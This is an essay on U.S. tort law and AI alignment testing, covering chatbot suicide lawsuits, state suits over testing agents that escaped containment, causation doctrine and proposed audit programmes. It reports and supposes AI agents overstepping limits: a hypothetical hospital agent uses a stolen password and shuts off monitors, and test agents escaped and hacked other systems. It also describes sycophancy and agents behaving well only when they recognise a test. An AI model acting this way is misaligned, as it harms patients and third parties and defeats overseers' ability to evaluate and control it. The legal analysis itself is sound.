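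In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on suicide, replacing an instruction to refuse conversations about it with an instruction to continue them. The new allegation could support punitive damages, but it makes testing less central. If a developer instructs a model to continue such conversations and it does, the model is doing what its developer intended, so the fault lies in the instruction rather than in misalignment.

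### The coordinated cases in California

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. OpenAI supported the grouping. The Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases, opposed it. Until a coordination judge took over, the order paused all twelve cases and barred new motions about evidence-gathering and further challenges to the complaints.

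The group has probably grown since. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits on 14 October, after a dozen earlier ones, and that the organisation expects the new cases to join the group.

The lawyers who asked for coordination described eight of the cases. They allege that OpenAI distributed ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails", and they say the cases involve the same product and even the same version. Coordination matters for the evidence on testing because one set of emails, test results and depositions about GPT-4o could serve every plaintiff. If the records show a careful process, they will also help OpenAI in every case.

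The failures differ, however, and so do the tests that might have caught them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, five of the eight are wrongful death claims, over people aged 16 to 48. Allan Brooks, a plaintiff who survived, says that ChatGPT drew him into delusions about a mathematical discovery. Tech Justice Law's *A. Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) accuses Altman of putting "a rushed market release" ahead of vulnerable users' safety. A test of how the model responds to talk of suicide might have missed Brooks's problem. He also has to overcome limits on claims for purely emotional harm, which the families of the dead do not face.

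Four of the eight cases rely on negligence per se. All four cite California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one adds manslaughter. These claims do little to establish what testing the law requires. Careless testing is not deliberate encouragement under the suicide law. The plaintiffs would have to treat ChatGPT's words as OpenAI's own act, with OpenAI's own intent, and little existing law supports that.

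The products liability claims could affect testing more. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's highest court held that once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under that rule, missing test results would hurt OpenAI rather than the plaintiff. So whether a chatbot is a product may matter more in California than in most states.

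Lawyers are pleading both strict liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco in June, lists two counts of strict products liability, negligence counts for design and for failure to warn, a third negligence count based on California's business code, and one count of negligent undertaking. Negligent undertaking applies to someone who takes on the job of protecting others and does it carelessly, so it fits a developer that chose to monitor for danger and then ignored its own alerts.

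### Garcia, the murder-suicide and Tumbler Ridge

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* got closest to trial before settling. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of her claims, including negligence. At that stage, judges assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide whether they would amount to a valid claim. The ruling therefore supports the view that a chatbot developer can owe its users a duty of care, but it is not evidence that Character.AI tested badly. The case settled in January 2026, before a jury could consider whether it had.

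The federal ruling of April 2026 decided even less. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a claim that ChatGPT played a part in a man's killing of his mother and then himself. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit in favor of related cases in state court, partly because the cases allege different harms. Mealey's *Colorado River Doesn’t Require Abstention In OpenAI Murder-Suicide Case* (2026) lists negligence among the claims that will proceed, but the judge was ruling on which court should hear them and did not address whether OpenAI had tested enough.

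First County Bank's case in the coordinated proceeding arises from the same deaths. The bank represents the estate of the mother, Suzanne Adams, and repeats the allegation that OpenAI crammed months of testing into a week. Her son was the one talking to ChatGPT, so she resembles the hospital patient more closely than Adam Raine does. She never accepted any terms of use, and a warning on her son's screen could not have protected her.

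The lawsuits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, also concern people who were not using the chatbot. In February 2026 an eighteen-year-old there killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 over violent content. It considered telling the police but decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. Victims' families say it should have warned the police.

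That dispute is mainly about what a company must do once its monitoring has found something. The best-known American precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take steps to protect the intended victim. A court might well refuse to extend the rule to a chatbot company, which is not a therapist and has hundreds of millions of users. If a court does extend it, a company that monitors will have a greater legal duty than one that doesn't, unless courts also require monitoring.

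### Harmful conversation and misalignment

In most of these cases, including *Raine*, the harm came through a person who read what the model wrote and then acted, whereas the hospital agent shut down the monitors by itself. OpenAI can therefore make arguments about the user's own choices that the hospital agent's developer could not. If a jury found for OpenAI on those grounds, the verdict would not be a judgment on its testing.

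But harmful conversation can still be a form of misalignment, for example when it results from sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training can produce sycophancy unintentionally, because users often reward agreement. In late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam Raine's death, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. The company later said that its usual tests and trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

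That account may be more useful to someone writing about alignment testing than any ruling so far. OpenAI's training had produced a tendency the company did not want. Its scores did not show the tendency, but a few testers had doubts about the model. A plaintiff harmed by that update could argue that a careful developer would have spent another week investigating those doubts. She would not need to show that OpenAI should have predicted the problem from theory. The update cannot explain Adam's death, but the Raines allege that the earlier version had the same tendency.

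The complaints mix this argument with a different one. The lawyers who sought coordination say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to create psychological dependence, with features such as a lasting memory, a human manner and "heightened sycophancy". The quality of OpenAI's tests becomes central if it didn't want these effects, but no alignment test could have been expected to reveal them as faults if it did. Plaintiffs can argue both in the alternative, but a general verdict would not show which one the jury believed.

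### The states' claims about safety

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. They used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share many identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also accuse it of hurrying from one release to the next with too little testing. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

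Florida had sued in June, and its claims go further. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists ten, including ordinary negligence. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* reports the familiar allegation that Altman cut short the testing of GPT-4o, and another that OpenAI gave safety only 1 to 2% of its computing power. A jury will probably give that percentage too much weight, because it doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any particular test.

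A deception claim concerns what the developer said about its testing. Suppose the hospital agent's developer advertised that it had "exhaustively tested" the agent for unauthorised access, when it had run 1,000 similar tests. The state could argue that the advertisement misled hospitals, even if a reasonable developer would have run no more tests than that. If the developer had tested nothing and advertised nothing, the deception claim would be much weaker, but the negligence claim would be stronger. The table shows how the question changes with the type of claim under California law.

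| Claim | What the court asks | Who decides | What the plaintiff can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Did the developer take reasonable care, including in its testing? | Jury | Damages |
| Strict products liability for design | Was the product less safe than consumers expect, or riskier than its benefits justify? | Jury | Damages |
| Unfair competition | Were the developer's business practices unlawful, unfair or misleading? | Judge | Court orders and money returned; also penalties if the state sues |
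| Public nuisance, brought by the state | Did the conduct substantially and unreasonably interfere with the public's rights? | Judge | An order to remove the danger |

The politics of these suits may matter as much as the law. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman as telling Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. Negligence law accepts the general idea that benefits can justify some harm, but jurors may dislike hearing it stated so openly, as Viscusi's mock jurors did.

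### Iowa's count and California's complaint

Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In August, Bird had led fifteen states in demanding answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of running an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight". The letter itself, Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), says that OpenAI never confirmed that its supposedly isolated testing environment was in fact isolated.

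A court can judge that sort of omission. Checking whether a test environment can reach the internet is routine and costs little compared with the damage a capable hacking agent could do. OpenAI could answer that it did check, and that the agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about. That answer fits the last escape in July better than the earlier ones. Bird may find it harder to show how a break-in at another AI company harmed people in Iowa.

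Of the first lawsuits, California's, filed on 16 November, comes closest to challenging alignment testing itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. It accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, with their safeguards removed and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed weeks of warnings, and admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

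Removing safeguards can be a sensible way to measure a model's full ability, so the better criticism is that OpenAI removed them without a secure enough environment. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counts as losing control. Even so, the figure would make it very difficult for OpenAI to argue that the next escape was unforeseeable.

The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of the attack. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. In its August timeline, OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity itself. A court would need the underlying records to settle this, but CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes Bonta's complaint that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

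OpenAI's public response appeals to industry custom. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since July. The first point has some support. METR testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them, according to CyberScoop. If so, OpenAI's methods may have been fairly ordinary. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, however, that cannot excuse OpenAI by itself, and OpenAI should have foreseen a danger that every laboratory has identified.

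Because Bonta is suing for public nuisance and wants a court order and penalties rather than compensation, he doesn't have to show that the agents physically damaged anything, which would be the greatest obstacle for a private victim. But public nuisance has its own requirements. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it was hazardous. That probably explains why Bonta stresses what OpenAI knew. OpenAI can reply that it never promoted the escapes, and that research on dangerous models, unlike lead paint in homes, is useful to the public.

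Four advocacy groups had filed a broader complaint a few days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It cites incidents at several laboratories, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. It also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups argue that no reliable method exists for controlling these systems and that the companies "must be stopped".

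This resembles the argument that releasing a model can itself be careless, but applies it to developing one at all. It is a poor basis for improving tests because, if no method works, a court cannot order a company to use a better one. The judge must either stop the work or leave it alone, and most judges would be reluctant to halt an industry. The groups must also show that they lost money or property, which California's unfair competition law requires of private plaintiffs. They have a plausible argument, because in 2023 the state's highest court let a medical association meet that requirement by showing that it had diverted staff time to deal with an insurer's policy.

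Bonta's narrower case is more likely to produce useful law. California's highest court held in 2020 that judges, not juries, decide unfair competition claims, even when the state seeks penalties. If the case reaches judgment, OpenAI can ask the judge to explain the main factual and legal grounds in writing. The judge could then say whether OpenAI should have stopped the run on 27 June, or what monitoring such a test needed, which a general verdict in *Raine* could not do. Later plaintiffs might be able to hold OpenAI to findings against it on issues it had fully contested.

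OpenAI may settle before a judgment, as Character.AI did. A judgment against OpenAI would not bind the hospital agent's developer. The patient's lawyers could cite the judge's reasoning about what careful testers do, but they would still have to prove that careful testing would have kept her monitor on.

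## Proving that better testing would have prevented the harm

Suppose the hospital told its agent to finish the updates by midnight, but none of the 1,000 tests the agent had passed included a deadline. When the agent has a deadline, it breaks in on about one run in ten. The patient has to prove that a careful developer would have tested the agent under time pressure and that this testing would have kept her monitor on, but most of the evidence is inside the company.

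### The developer's own files

American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other before trial and question its employees under oath, a stage called discovery. The patient's lawyers would ask for the test plan, because it may list deadline tests that a manager later cut. If it does, the developer can hardly argue that nobody would have thought of them. The lawyers would also want the raw results, including failures that staff dismissed as glitches, and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. A developer can withhold confidential legal advice, but it cannot withhold a test result just because a lawyer was copied on the email. Judges usually restrict who may read documents that contain trade secrets.

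Hurwitz and Lu expect documented internal processes to be the most concrete standard that courts see while a technology is young. A memo from a dissenting employee is harder to interpret. In a company with hundreds of researchers, somebody will object to almost every release, and a jury can learn very little from "we need more time." "We haven't tried deadlines, and customers set them constantly" is much better evidence, because it identifies the missing test and proves that the developer knew about the gap. It would help the Raines if the staff whom Altman allegedly overruled had asked for tests of long conversations.

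If the files contain little evidence, the patient can still point to how the agent works. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts use an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A missing alarm would then count against the system's designers. This seems useful for judging safeguards but much less useful for judging tests, because an untested agent can have the same safeguards as a well-tested one.

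### Expert witnesses

Jurors cannot judge a propensity evaluation from everyday experience, so the patient will probably need an expert. In federal court, the judge first decides under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence whether the jury may hear that expert. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs and whether the field accepts it. Alignment testing is weak on the third factor because nobody knows the error rates of most tests.

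The decisions that Hurwitz and Lu collected suggest how an expert can pass this review. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond* (2001), a federal court in New Jersey excluded an expert who had listed the relevant standards in his report but never applied them. In *Holmes v. Wing* (2009), a court criticised an expert for ignoring an existing test for "foot slip". Other judges have admitted experts who cited no standard and left the jury to decide how much that mattered. An expert who tells the court only that "more testing" would have caught the fault therefore risks exclusion. It would be safer to name the test and identify a laboratory that was running it before the release.

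The expert can also run the missing test if the developer kept the model's weights, because those weights are the exact model that shut down the monitors. If the judge orders access, fifty runs in which the model faces a deadline would be better evidence than anyone's opinion. The developer will object that the expert already knew what to look for. One answer is to use scenarios written before the accident, such as a rival's published tests.

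The patient may struggle to find an expert at all. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of frontier developers founded and largely staff many of the leading independent testing organisations. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that many still own shares or options in their old employers and have friends there. Their organisations also rely on developers to give them access to models voluntarily, so they could lose their work if they testified against one. He thinks academics have different but also powerful reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

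These ties don't make such people dishonest, and a jury can hear about them. But a plaintiff can't call a witness who declines to get involved. Federal judges may appoint their own expert, which would help, but they rarely do. Free tools such as Petri let a competent outsider with ordinary access to a model run some alignment tests without the developer's help.

### Hindsight

Jurors hear the evidence already knowing that a patient was hurt. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. This hindsight bias is a serious problem when a jury has to judge the developer as of the day of release.

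Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured the effect with a story based on a real accident on the Buffalo River. One group of participants watched a slide show in which a city was deciding whether to pay someone to tend a bridge through the coming winter. A second group heard the same expert testimony as part of a trial, after ice had destroyed the bridge. A third group also saw the trial, but the judge warned them that it is hard to estimate an event's likelihood once it has happened.

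Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that only 24% of the people who did not know about the accident said the city should hire a bridge tender, while 56.9% of those who did know said it should have hired one. The judge's warning made no significant difference. The experiment used a slide show, which is a poor substitute for a long trial with real deliberation, but the gap is large enough to worry any developer whose defence is that the risk looked small. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, considers a jury instruction against hindsight bias promising, so the developer's lawyers should still ask for one.

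Jurors do not have to ignore the outcome completely. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that an outcome can be evidence of how likely an event was and how good the decision was, and finds that courts handle such evidence inconsistently. Suppose the developer estimated that its agent would break into one locked server in 10,000, and the agent broke into one of the first twenty it met. If the estimate had been right, the chance of a break-in among those twenty would have been only about 0.2%, so the estimate was probably wrong. The jury would still have to decide whether a careful developer would have made the same mistake.

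### When the accident itself is evidence of carelessness

In some cases a plaintiff can prove breach without showing exactly what the defendant did wrong. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. He could not explain why it fell, but the court let a jury infer carelessness because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses when people handle them properly. This rule is called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

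American courts use two versions of res ipsa loquitur, the doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the accident itself. Under the older version, courts ask whether the defendant had exclusive control of what caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks exclusive control does little to distinguish careless AI developers from careful ones. Under the newer version, from the Third Restatement, courts ask whether accidents of this type ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position were negligent. He considers this version a better fit but too vague for judges to apply to AI.

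He therefore proposes a malfunction inference, borrowed from products liability. A plaintiff who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned could take the question of breach to the jury without expert testimony or other evidence of carelessness. He suggests two definitions of malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under one, the model behaves much as a person would and does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Under the other, it violates a clear safety expectation held by its user or by outsiders. The hospital agent probably meets both definitions, since a human technician who used someone else's password to enter a forbidden server might well be committing a computer crime.

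The inference could have either of two effects:

- **A permitted inference.** The jury may find the developer careless from the malfunction alone, but it does not have to. The patient still has the burden of proof, so she loses if the jury thinks the evidence is evenly balanced.
- **A shifted burden.** The jury must find the developer careless unless the developer proves that it probably took reasonable care. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer loses.

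Ramakrishnan argues that a serious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed a major risk, or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. This inference becomes less reliable as more developers test well. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose developers release 1,000 agents, 900 of them after good testing and 100 after poor testing. If 2% of the well-tested agents and 10% of the poorly tested ones cause a serious incident, the well-tested agents will cause 18 incidents and the poorly tested ones 10. Poorly tested agents would then account for only 36% of the incidents, even though each is five times as likely to cause one. If half of the agents were poorly tested, the figure would be 83%.

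A developer could test well and still be unlucky. Suppose it tried many kinds of deadline, found no break-ins, added clear instructions and switched on its alarm, but the agent still broke in because of an odd combination of circumstances. Under a permitted inference, the developer can show the jury its records and has a good chance of winning, although hindsight bias will hurt it. Under a shifted burden, it can still win if those records are convincing, but it loses if qualified experts disagree about whether its tests were adequate and the jury cannot decide between them. That could happen often in a field with so little settled practice.

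The permitted inference therefore seems the better general rule. Shifting the burden makes more sense when the developer has lost its test records or never kept any, since the patient cannot be expected to reconstruct them. Ramakrishnan accepts that either version would bring negligence closer to strict liability in practice. Either might also lead plaintiffs to uncover less information about how companies test. He replies that it may be wrong to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public, and that the prospect of punitive damages will encourage many plaintiffs to investigate anyway.

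### Four links between the missing test and the injury

Showing that a deadline test would probably have prevented the patient's injury takes four steps. The table gives each step an invented probability of 80%, assuming the earlier steps hold.

| Link | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The developer would have run the test properly | 80% | 80% |
| The test would have shown the fault | 80% | 64% |
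| The developer would have changed the agent or its release | 80% | 51% |
| The change would have kept this patient's monitor on | 80% | 41% |

Each link looks strong, but the chance that all four hold is only 41%, below the usual threshold of more likely than not. If the four links were equally likely, each would need a probability above 84% to meet that threshold. Jurors seldom multiply probabilities, and a plaintiff's lawyer who proves four plausible steps one at a time may well persuade them. But the developer's lawyers will do the multiplication, and may ask the judge to dismiss the case before a jury hears it.

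The patient can improve these figures. The first link should usually be easy to prove, because the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care, and a careful developer would have run the test properly. The parties can still argue about how many times a careful developer would have run it.

She can prove the second by having her expert run the test. If the agent breaks in during one in ten runs under a deadline, fifty such runs have a 99.5% chance of including at least one break-in. Replacing 80% with that figure raises the total from 41% to 51%, just enough to win.

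The developer might reply that the agent would have recognised the test and behaved. In the worst case, the agent suspects a test in 96% of runs and never breaks in during those runs. Only two of the fifty runs could then show a break-in, and the chance of seeing one would fall to 19%. But this defence would require the developer to argue that its own kind of testing does not work, which it would be reluctant to tell customers. The patient's expert could answer that a careful developer would have done more runs. With 500, about 20 could show a break-in, and the chance of seeing one would be 88%. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price, those 500 runs would cost $920.

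To contest the third link, the developer would have to argue that it might have released the agent unchanged even after seeing it break in. That argument could persuade a jury on causation, but also convince the jury that the developer deserves punitive damages. English law limits the argument. In *Bolitho*, a doctor failed to attend a child who was struggling to breathe, and said that she would not have put a tube in his airway even if she had come. The House of Lords accepted that a defendant cannot escape liability by saying that she would have committed another breach of duty. The hospital won because the judge found that not inserting a tube would have been reasonable.

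The fourth link depends on which change the patient proposes. Keeping the agent away from the monitor server would almost certainly have protected her, while further training might only have made a break-in less likely. She should avoid arguing that the developer ought to have built a safer model. LexBlog's *No Duty to Innovate* (2026) describes a suit against Gilead by people who blamed their injuries on its HIV drug. They conceded that the drug was not defective but argued that Gilead had unreasonably delayed a safer one. In August 2026 the California Supreme Court (2026) rejected that theory where the alternative had not yet gone through large clinical trials or received federal approval. The decision concerned prescription drugs, but a developer would surely cite it against anyone whose case depended on a model that did not yet exist.

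The patient can also choose a theory that requires her to prove fewer causal steps. If the developer had not turned on its login alarm for customers, she would need to prove only that the alarm would have sounded and that somebody would have responded in time.

### How courts relax the proof

Judges have often made causation easier to prove when the ordinary rule would defeat a whole group of deserving plaintiffs. One method is the heeding presumption, which applies when a company failed to warn of a danger. Nobody can be sure that the injured person would have followed a warning that did not exist, so many courts presume that she would have unless the company produces evidence otherwise. A court could apply this presumption fairly directly if the developer never told the hospital that it had not tested the agent with deadlines. Only a bolder court would presume that a developer would have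 heeded its own test results, but the logic is similar. Treating the third link as certain would raise the original 41% to 51%.

*Zuchowicz v. United States* (Calabresi, 1998) provides a more general rule. In 1989 a naval hospital pharmacy told Patricia Zuchowicz to take 1,600 milligrams of Danocrine a day, twice the maximum dose. She did so for a month, and by October she had primary pulmonary hypertension, a rare and fatal lung disease. She died in 1991. The government admitted carelessness but disputed causation. Nobody had formally studied the drug at such a high dose, so her husband had to prove both that Danocrine caused the disease and that the overdose, rather than the drug at a normal dose, was responsible.

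Judge Guido Calabresi, writing for a federal appeals court, reasoned that an act may be negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident. If that kind of accident then happens, a court or jury may conclude that the negligence caused it, and the defendant has to produce evidence that it did not. The court upheld an award of just over $1 million.

The same reasoning applies well to a developer that skipped the deadline test. Skipping it was careless because it made it more likely that an agent that breaks in under pressure would reach hospitals, and that is what happened. The developer would then have to produce evidence that the test would have made no difference. The rule would not help the patient if the developer had skipped only a test of whether the model helps with biological weapons, because skipping that test does not make this kind of harm more likely. Calabresi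 gives the example of a speeding tram hit by a falling tree. The tram was under the tree because it was speeding, but speeding does not make trees more likely to fall on trams.

*Zuchowicz* has limits as a precedent. The court applied Connecticut law, and the husband had some direct evidence, because a lung specialist testified that the timing of the illness pointed to the overdose. Abraham (2013), in *Self-Proving Causation*, calls *Zuchowicz* the most "salient and provocative" case in which proof of negligence also helps to prove causation.

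The rule is also less likely to help if both sides agree that the missing test was weak. In the California Court of Appeal's *Simmons v. West Covina Medical Clinic* (1989), a clinic had not told a pregnant woman about a blood test, and her son was born with Down's syndrome. The clinic conceded negligence for the purposes of its motion, but the court still ruled for the clinic without a trial because the test would have had only about a 20% chance of detecting the condition.

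*Simmons* shows a gap between breach and causation. The Hand formula can require a test that finds only 40% of dangerous models if the possible harm is large enough. But a plaintiff who proves that a developer carelessly skipped the test may still lose every time, because it would probably have missed the fault. *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (1983), an economics paper, shows that a fixed threshold such as 50% can distort the incentive to take care in this way. In medical cases, some states let a patient recover part of her damages for a lost chance of a better outcome. If the same principle applied to alignment testing, a plaintiff would recover 41% of her damages when testing had a 41% chance of preventing the harm. Courts have mostly kept that rule within medicine, though it would suit imperfect alignment tests fairly well.

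California has another precedent that is more helpful to plaintiffs. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. Nobody saw it happen. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that the missing lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. Similarly, a developer that skips a test leaves the patient without a record of what the test would have found. The argument is weaker if the developer still has the model and lets the patient's expert test it.

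### Whether the difficulty favours strict liability

Weil treats this burden of proof as a reason to prefer strict liability, under which a plaintiff would not have to show that inadequate testing led to the malfunction. He argues that in a negligence case, even a plaintiff who proves that a developer tested too little may be unable to show this, because nobody can trace the cause through the model's inner workings.

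Ramakrishnan replies that this underestimates how flexible courts are. Besides the heeding presumption and *Zuchowicz*, he cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a captain did not turn back to search for a sailor last seen more than five hours before the crew noticed he was missing. Nobody could show that a search would have found the man alive, but a federal appeals court held the shipowner liable. Juries also usually decide breach and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness tends to make up for weaker evidence of causation.

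Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability would leave some causation problems unsolved. If a teenager with an existing mental illness kills himself after talking to a chatbot, his family must still prove that the chatbot contributed to his death. Judges often relax this requirement because the defendant was clearly careless. Under strict liability, they might relax it without admitting it, or they might dismiss more cases, though he calls the second possibility speculative.

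His reply works well for that family but less well for the hospital patient. The agent clearly caused the outage, so under strict liability she would not have to prove any of the four links. The flexible rules only make the links easier to prove, and those rules vary from state to state. Weil is right that she would be better off under strict liability. Whether that justifies strict liability for every developer also depends on its drawbacks, such as discouraging the release of models that do more good than harm.

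### Blaming the model

California has barred one possible defence since 1 January 2026. Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The hospital agent's developer therefore could not defend itself by saying that the agent decided to use the password on its own.

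The law may change few results. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis for legislators, *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which the defence had succeeded. It cited Air Canada's attempt to argue that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" after the chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about a discount. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

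Business groups feared that the bill would also exclude legitimate evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025, and the final text expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. So the developer could still argue that a deadline test would have missed the problem. It could also blame the hospital for leaving an administrator's password in an old file. If a California jury divided the fault between them, the developer would pay only its share of the damages for pain and suffering, but it could still have to pay all of the patient's medical bills and lost wages.

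## Four testing programmes judged by the standard

A developer has to plan its whole testing programme before anybody is hurt, and a plaintiff can later base a claim on a single careless omission. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 set out what an adequate programme would contain. A plaintiff's expert could use them as a checklist even though they are not law, and a developer could use them to find its own gaps first.

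The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a draft bill that any state legislature could adopt. It would treat frontier models as products, and it lists what courts should look for in a developer's testing. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) borrows from nuclear power and aviation in proposing that developers document their safety work throughout development and submit to independent audits. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for AI agents, made up of four design features. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives outside audits their fullest treatment. Its co-authors include Ramakrishnan and Weil, though not every co-author endorses every claim.

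The proposals overlap enough to reduce to seven components.

| Component | Legal reason | Where the proposals differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of what the model can do and what it tends to do, in its likely uses | The law presumes that a developer knows what an expert would have found out | The Future of Life Institute names capability tests but not propensity tests |
| New tests after retraining or a change of use | An old result is weak evidence about a changed model | Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions fail |
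| Investigation of bad results | A warning makes later harm foreseeable | Kierans and colleagues want a safety board that can halt development |
| Limits, approvals and alarms suited to the model's autonomy | They are often the cheapest way to prevent harm | Yao asks whether they exist, the Future of Life Institute whether people can use them in practice |
| A check by someone independent | Developers have a financial reason to judge their own tests kindly | Some proposals require outside auditors, others only sufficiently independent testers |
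| A written argument for release | The jury must judge the decision as it looked on the day | Researchers disagree about whether safety cases suit AI |
| Records | Without them neither side can prove what happened | The Future of Life Institute would require six years of records, while Yao stresses tamper-evident logs |

The sharpest disagreement is about what a developer should get in return. Kierans and colleagues would cap the liability of certified developers, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does for nuclear operators. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, following a regulation, a standard or industry practice would not by itself defeat a claim. Ordinary negligence law is closer to the bill on this point.

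Kierans and colleagues also argue that many developers are already in breach, because federal guidance suggests having a plan to halt dangerous development and those developers seem to have none. This goes too far, because voluntary guidance is only evidence of reasonable care, and a missing plan matters in court only if it contributed to an injury.

### Features that a court can see

Yao's four features are a confirmation step before any high-risk action, a display of how uncertain the agent is, regular checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and tamper-evident logs. In one of his examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. A confirmation step would have prevented that agreement and also stopped the hospital agent before it used the administrator's password.

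A confirmation step appeals to a court because anyone can establish whether it exists, whereas judging the quality of a propensity evaluation takes experts. But a step that exists can still fail. A technician who has approved forty harmless requests that evening may approve the forty-first without reading it, and Yao accepts that users may get used to such prompts. The Future of Life Institute's bill deals with this better. Under the bill, it matters whether the developer tested its controls under realistic conditions, and a control that nobody could practically use counts for little. The features therefore need testing themselves and do not replace it.

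### Graded audits

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Length | Cost | What it can find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between a company's documents and its practice |
| 2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Sloppy practices, favourable results picked out from others | Problems in systems the auditors did not sample |
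| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most corner-cutting and concealment | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, so a plaintiff could not fairly blame a developer for not reaching either that year.

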